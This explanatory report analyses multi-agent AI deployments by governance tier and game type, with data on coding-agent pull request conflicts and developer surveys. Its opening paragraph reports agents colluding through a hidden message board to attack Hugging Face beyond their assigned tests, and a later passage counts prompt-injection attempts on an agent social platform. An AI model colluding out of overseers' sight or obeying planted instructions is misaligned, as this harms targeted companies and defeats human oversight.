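Agents can also collude on things other than prices. Anderson describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents, assigned to complete security tests independently, set up a hidden message board and helped one another attack the AI company Hugging Face. One agent cited its peers' ongoing attacks as a reason to continue. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. That training is meant to produce better teammates, but Anderson warns that strong deference to a group's goals also makes large-scale collusion more likely.

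## Where deployed systems fall

Researchers can give the agents in an experiment any goals, from completing a shared project to using three incompatible programming languages. For real deployments, surveys and public code show how often several agents work side by side, but they seldom record who asked for the work. Classifying these deployments therefore takes some judgement.

### Who governs the agents

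*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers. A deployment's tier depends on the least governance shared by any two of its interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Shared interests | Clashing interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | One company's agents fix its bugs | Departments compete for the company's token quota |
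| Federated | Several organisations follow common rules, which they agree on or accept from a platform | Contributors' agents work on one open-source program | A buyer's agent bargains with a supplier's |
| Open | No common authority | Strangers' agents adopt one format for contact details | One agent tries to hijack another |

A system's tier tends to match the type of game its agents play because agents inside one company usually serve compatible goals, and the company can rewrite their instructions if they do not. Agents from different organisations more often have something to gain at each other's expense. Reid and colleagues accordingly introduce failures of strategy and incentive only at the federated tier. For the singular tier, they describe misunderstandings between agents and errors that spread from one agent to the next.

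The overlap is imperfect, however. Agents governed by one company can still face the same social dilemma as the ten researchers if each department tells its agents to finish its own jobs and the quota is too small for all of them. Reid and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a division or team count as an "organisation". Their example of an overused digital resource is a pool of API credits that a single organisation gives to a team of agents, yet it appears in their chapter on federated governance.

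Strangers can also face a pure coordination problem. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, agents have their own computers and pursue goals together. Reid and colleagues describe how these agents built a public repository where outside agents could find and contact them, and revised its conventions when they caused friction. This is a coordination game by the deviation test, because an agent that ignored a convention everyone else used would only make itself harder to reach. No authority governs the game.

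The tier determines who could impose a remedy, and the type of game determines what the remedy has to achieve. A company can cap each department's tokens. Nobody can impose such a cap on the open internet, but a useful standard can work there without anyone imposing it.

Organisations can misjudge their own tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build a customer-service agent for human users and assume that the company governs the whole system. If a customer then sends their own agent, the system has a second principal, whose agent the company doesn't control.

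### Seven kinds of deployment

The table applies the deviation test to common deployments. "Coordination" includes the common-interest games of a team with one goal.

| Deployment | Principals | What is scarce | Likely type of game | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents under one orchestrator | One user | Tokens and the user's attention | Coordination | High |
| Coding-agent team | One developer or company | Test machines, and files that two agents can't safely edit at once | Coordination | High, unless each agent has its own score |
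| Several developers' agents in one repository | Each developer, and the project's owner | Control of shared code, and reviewers' time | Mostly coordination; chicken if requests are incompatible | Medium |
| Organisation-wide quota | Each employee or department | Tokens or requests | Coordination if there is enough for everyone; often a social dilemma in a shortage | Low without usage records |
| Group orders and calendars | Each person in the group | Money or free time | Coordination or battle of the sexes | Low |
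| Marketplaces | Buyers and competing sellers | Customers, and the gain from each sale | Bargaining between buyer and seller; social dilemma among sellers | High that interests clash, medium on the exact game |
| Open internet | Often strangers, sometimes unknown | Attention, trust and the capacity of websites | Anything from coordination to pure conflict | Low |

The first two rows are the safest because the agents have one principal and usually inherit its goal. Some multi-agent systems hardly involve a game. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service designs in which a router passes each query, with the full context, to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time.

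The third row covers a wide range of cases. Reid and colleagues treat open-source projects such as OpenClaw, a framework for building personal agents, as cooperative because the contributors' agents all work on one program under its maintainers' rules. But contributors can want different things from the program. They may also compete for the maintainers' time, and then a developer whose agents submit twice as many changes could gain at the others' expense.

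The type of game a quota creates can change within a day. On a quiet night, instances may only need to space out their requests, but by the afternoon there may not be enough quota for all of them.

The classification of group orders is based on simulations, such as the shared food carts in *Worse Together*. The classification of calendars has a firmer basis, because Reid and colleagues list calendars, documents and codebases as places where agents acting for different people in an organisation may already interact.

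Many marketplace agents still deal with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents arrange freight for companies including DHL, mostly with human carriers. Using agents on both sides would be a small further step. In retail, automated pricing systems already respond to competitors' prices many times a day, and rivals that buy the same system could be running copies of it against each other.

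The open internet is the hardest setting to classify because agents' interests conflict to different degrees there. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden or open instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, for other agents to read and obey. An attacker and its target have opposed interests, but two shopping agents that visit the same website may conflict only over its capacity.

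### Agents at work on the same code

Coding is the only area with large-scale data on how often agents' work overlaps. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined a curated set of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened in 2,807 open-source repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository, and such overlaps occurred in 40.2% of the repositories. Extending each pull request's open period by a day at both ends raised the share of overlapping pull requests to 93.3%.

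In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, though instances of one product do not always run the same model. Xu and colleagues caution that how the dataset was collected may have made pairs from different products look rarer than they are.

Two overlapping pull requests may come from agents that never ran at the same time, because a pull request stays open while it waits for review. Busy repositories also dominate the data, with the top ten accounting for 91.4% of the overlapping pairs. But overlap was common in quiet repositories too. In those with fewer than six agent pull requests, about 53% of the pull requests overlapped.

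The mix of products has changed a lot since the dataset was collected. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in it and Claude Code wrote 1.4%. By mid-2026, 39% of professional developers were using Claude Code at work and 16% were using Codex, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers. The overlap rate in the older data ranged from 39.7% for Claude Code to 82.5% for the coding agent Devin, so the overall rate could be quite different today.

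Xu and colleagues also merged a sample of the overlapping pairs to see how often Git reported a conflict. They later reanalysed the sample, comparing pairs within the same repositories. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) instead tested whether an agent's pull request conflicted with the main version of the project.

| What Git merged | Conflict rate | Main limit of the sample |
|---|---|---|
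| Two pull requests from one product | 19.8% of 601 pairs | One pair per repository |
| Two pull requests from different products | 41.7% of 115 pairs | Only 122 repositories had such pairs |
| One product, matched repositories | 28.3% of 60 pairs | Small |
| Different products, the same repositories | 43.3% of 60 pairs | Small |
| One pull request and the main version | 27.7% of 107,026 pull requests | Leaves out merged pull requests |

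Different products appear to conflict twice as often as copies of one product, but the matched comparison weakens the case that this is because copies have compatible habits. A difference as large as the one in the 60 repositories would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the type of pair had no effect. Subramanian and colleagues also calculated that, given the particular products in the mixed pairs, the expected conflict rate was 37.4%, close to the 41.7% observed. They therefore do not claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

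Sampling one pair per repository kept a few busy projects from dominating, but it also means that 19.8% is not the rate for a randomly chosen pair. Subramanian and colleagues found that only 7.4% of 577,045 overlapping pairs had edited a file in common, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration.

The rate of conflict with the main version probably overstates the problem. Ogenrwot and Businge began with 932,791 pull requests and kept the 142,652 that were still open or that projects had closed without merging. If none of the excluded pull requests had conflicted, the rate for the whole set would be about 4%. Some merged pull requests must have had conflicts that somebody resolved before merging, so the true rate is higher. The rate also counts clashes with code that people wrote.

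None of these rates shows what kind of game the agents were in. In 27% of the conflicts between pull requests that Xu and colleagues recorded, one pull request changed a file that the other deleted. The second agent may not have known about the first one's work, or the two developers may have disagreed about whether to keep the feature.

### People who run several agents

Surveys show that the use of agents has grown quickly, but their estimates of how far differ. JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 people, found that 50% used agents at work at least weekly. Its respondents included students, academic researchers and executives, which may explain part of the gap. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to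 29% of the GitHub projects it examined had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

Only the Stack Overflow survey asked about using several agents. In their current workflows, 69% of respondents used a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents, and 16% used several overlapping or coordinated agents. Daily use was more common among people with several agents, at 85% for specialised agents and 77% for coordinated agents, compared with 54% for a single agent. If each respondent belongs to one group, about 42% of daily users had more than one agent. The survey does not show whether those agents ran at the same time or used the same model.

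*ParallelPilot* reports interviews with 14 people who run several agents at once. They estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several sessions running, 48.6% with one session, and 6.1% without AI. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Participants' maximums were generally between three and eight, although one described delegating small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

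Participants mostly started extra sessions to use the time spent waiting for another agent, a build or a test. Their attention then became the scarce resource. They lost track of what they had asked each session to do, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Because the sessions all worked for the same person, an agent that interrupted constantly would not advance that person's goals if it delayed more important work in another session.

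These figures are weak evidence about developers in general. All 14 participants came from one Microsoft research organisation, half were PhD interns, and the researchers specifically recruited people with extensive experience of parallel sessions. The interviews show how a person can manage several agents, but they do not measure how common this is.

### One principal or many

Most agents working together today probably have one principal and therefore face problems of coordination. Coding products start helpers to carry out parts of one user's request, and even the 1,000 agents of the Fermat run shared one goal. Reid and colleagues report that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely design systems in which several agents coordinate. One exception they name is helpers in coding tools, which fit the single-principal pattern. Their account comes from conversations with a selection of companies,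 including marketplaces, insurers and startups, so it is informed testimony and does not measure how common such systems are.

The large share of people who use a single agent is weaker evidence for this case than it might seem. Ten colleagues who each run one agent would all tell a survey that they use a single agent, but their agents could still compete for a shared quota or overwrite one another's code. Reid and colleagues note that such encounters can happen even when nobody has designed a system of connected agents.

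The opposing view is that agents serving different people are the fast-growing case. Stack Overflow's figures partly support this. The share of respondents who used agents at work rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026. If two colleagues adopt agents independently, the chance that both use one rises from about 10% to 35%. Encounters between different people's agents can therefore grow much faster than the number of users.

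Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases and lets shops recognise that an agent is buying. Reid and colleagues also report that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. These are further signs of growth, but neither shows how many transactions had agents on both sides.

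Industry forecasts do not support either view. Anthropic predicted that coordinated teams would replace single agents in 2026. That shift would mostly add agents with a common principal, but Anthropic sells such agents, and its prediction is not usage data. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes a similar shift of attention from individual agents to teams, and a longer-term hope that agents will also negotiate with other agent systems. The AI Village, which Kozobarich observed, has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day, but it is a research project, so its growth is weak evidence about commercial use.

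Both views can be right, because the answer depends on whether one counts tasks or pairs of agents. Suppose ten developers share a codebase and each runs a team of three agents on one task. Every task has one principal, so a count of tasks would find only single-principal teams. But the 30 agents form 435 pairs, and in 405 of them (93%) the two agents work for different developers. The agents in most of these 405 pairs may never affect each other, but a count of tasks would miss those that do.

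### What a count would need

Nobody has counted deployments by payoff structure. Counting pairs of agents that used the same resource in the same hour would be more useful than counting tasks or products, because it would include unplanned encounters and leave out agents that never affect each other.

Researchers would need to know whom each agent in a pair was working for, but the pull request studies sorted pairs by product, not by the person who made the request. This is harder to find out across organisations because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each organisation normally keeps its logs and identity records to itself.

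They would also need to know what was scarce at the time and what each user had asked for. A log of rejected requests could show whether demand really exceeded a quota. Users' instructions could show whether anyone was willing to wait, but those instructions are often private. AI providers hold both kinds of record for their own models, but not for a rival's agent that their model is trading with.

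The last step would be to apply the deviation test to a random sample of encounters. Two people could independently judge whether either agent would have done better for its user by breaking the best available plan, and report how often they disagreed. The sample should include private codebases and encounters where nothing went wrong. A sample of failures alone would overstate conflict and miss agents that had a reason to break a plan but kept to it.

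A single company could start by recording for one month which jobs its token quota delayed, and asking the owners of the jobs that ran whether they would have let the delayed ones go first. The company mainly needs a better schedule if most owners would have agreed, and a limit that its agents cannot exceed if most would have refused.
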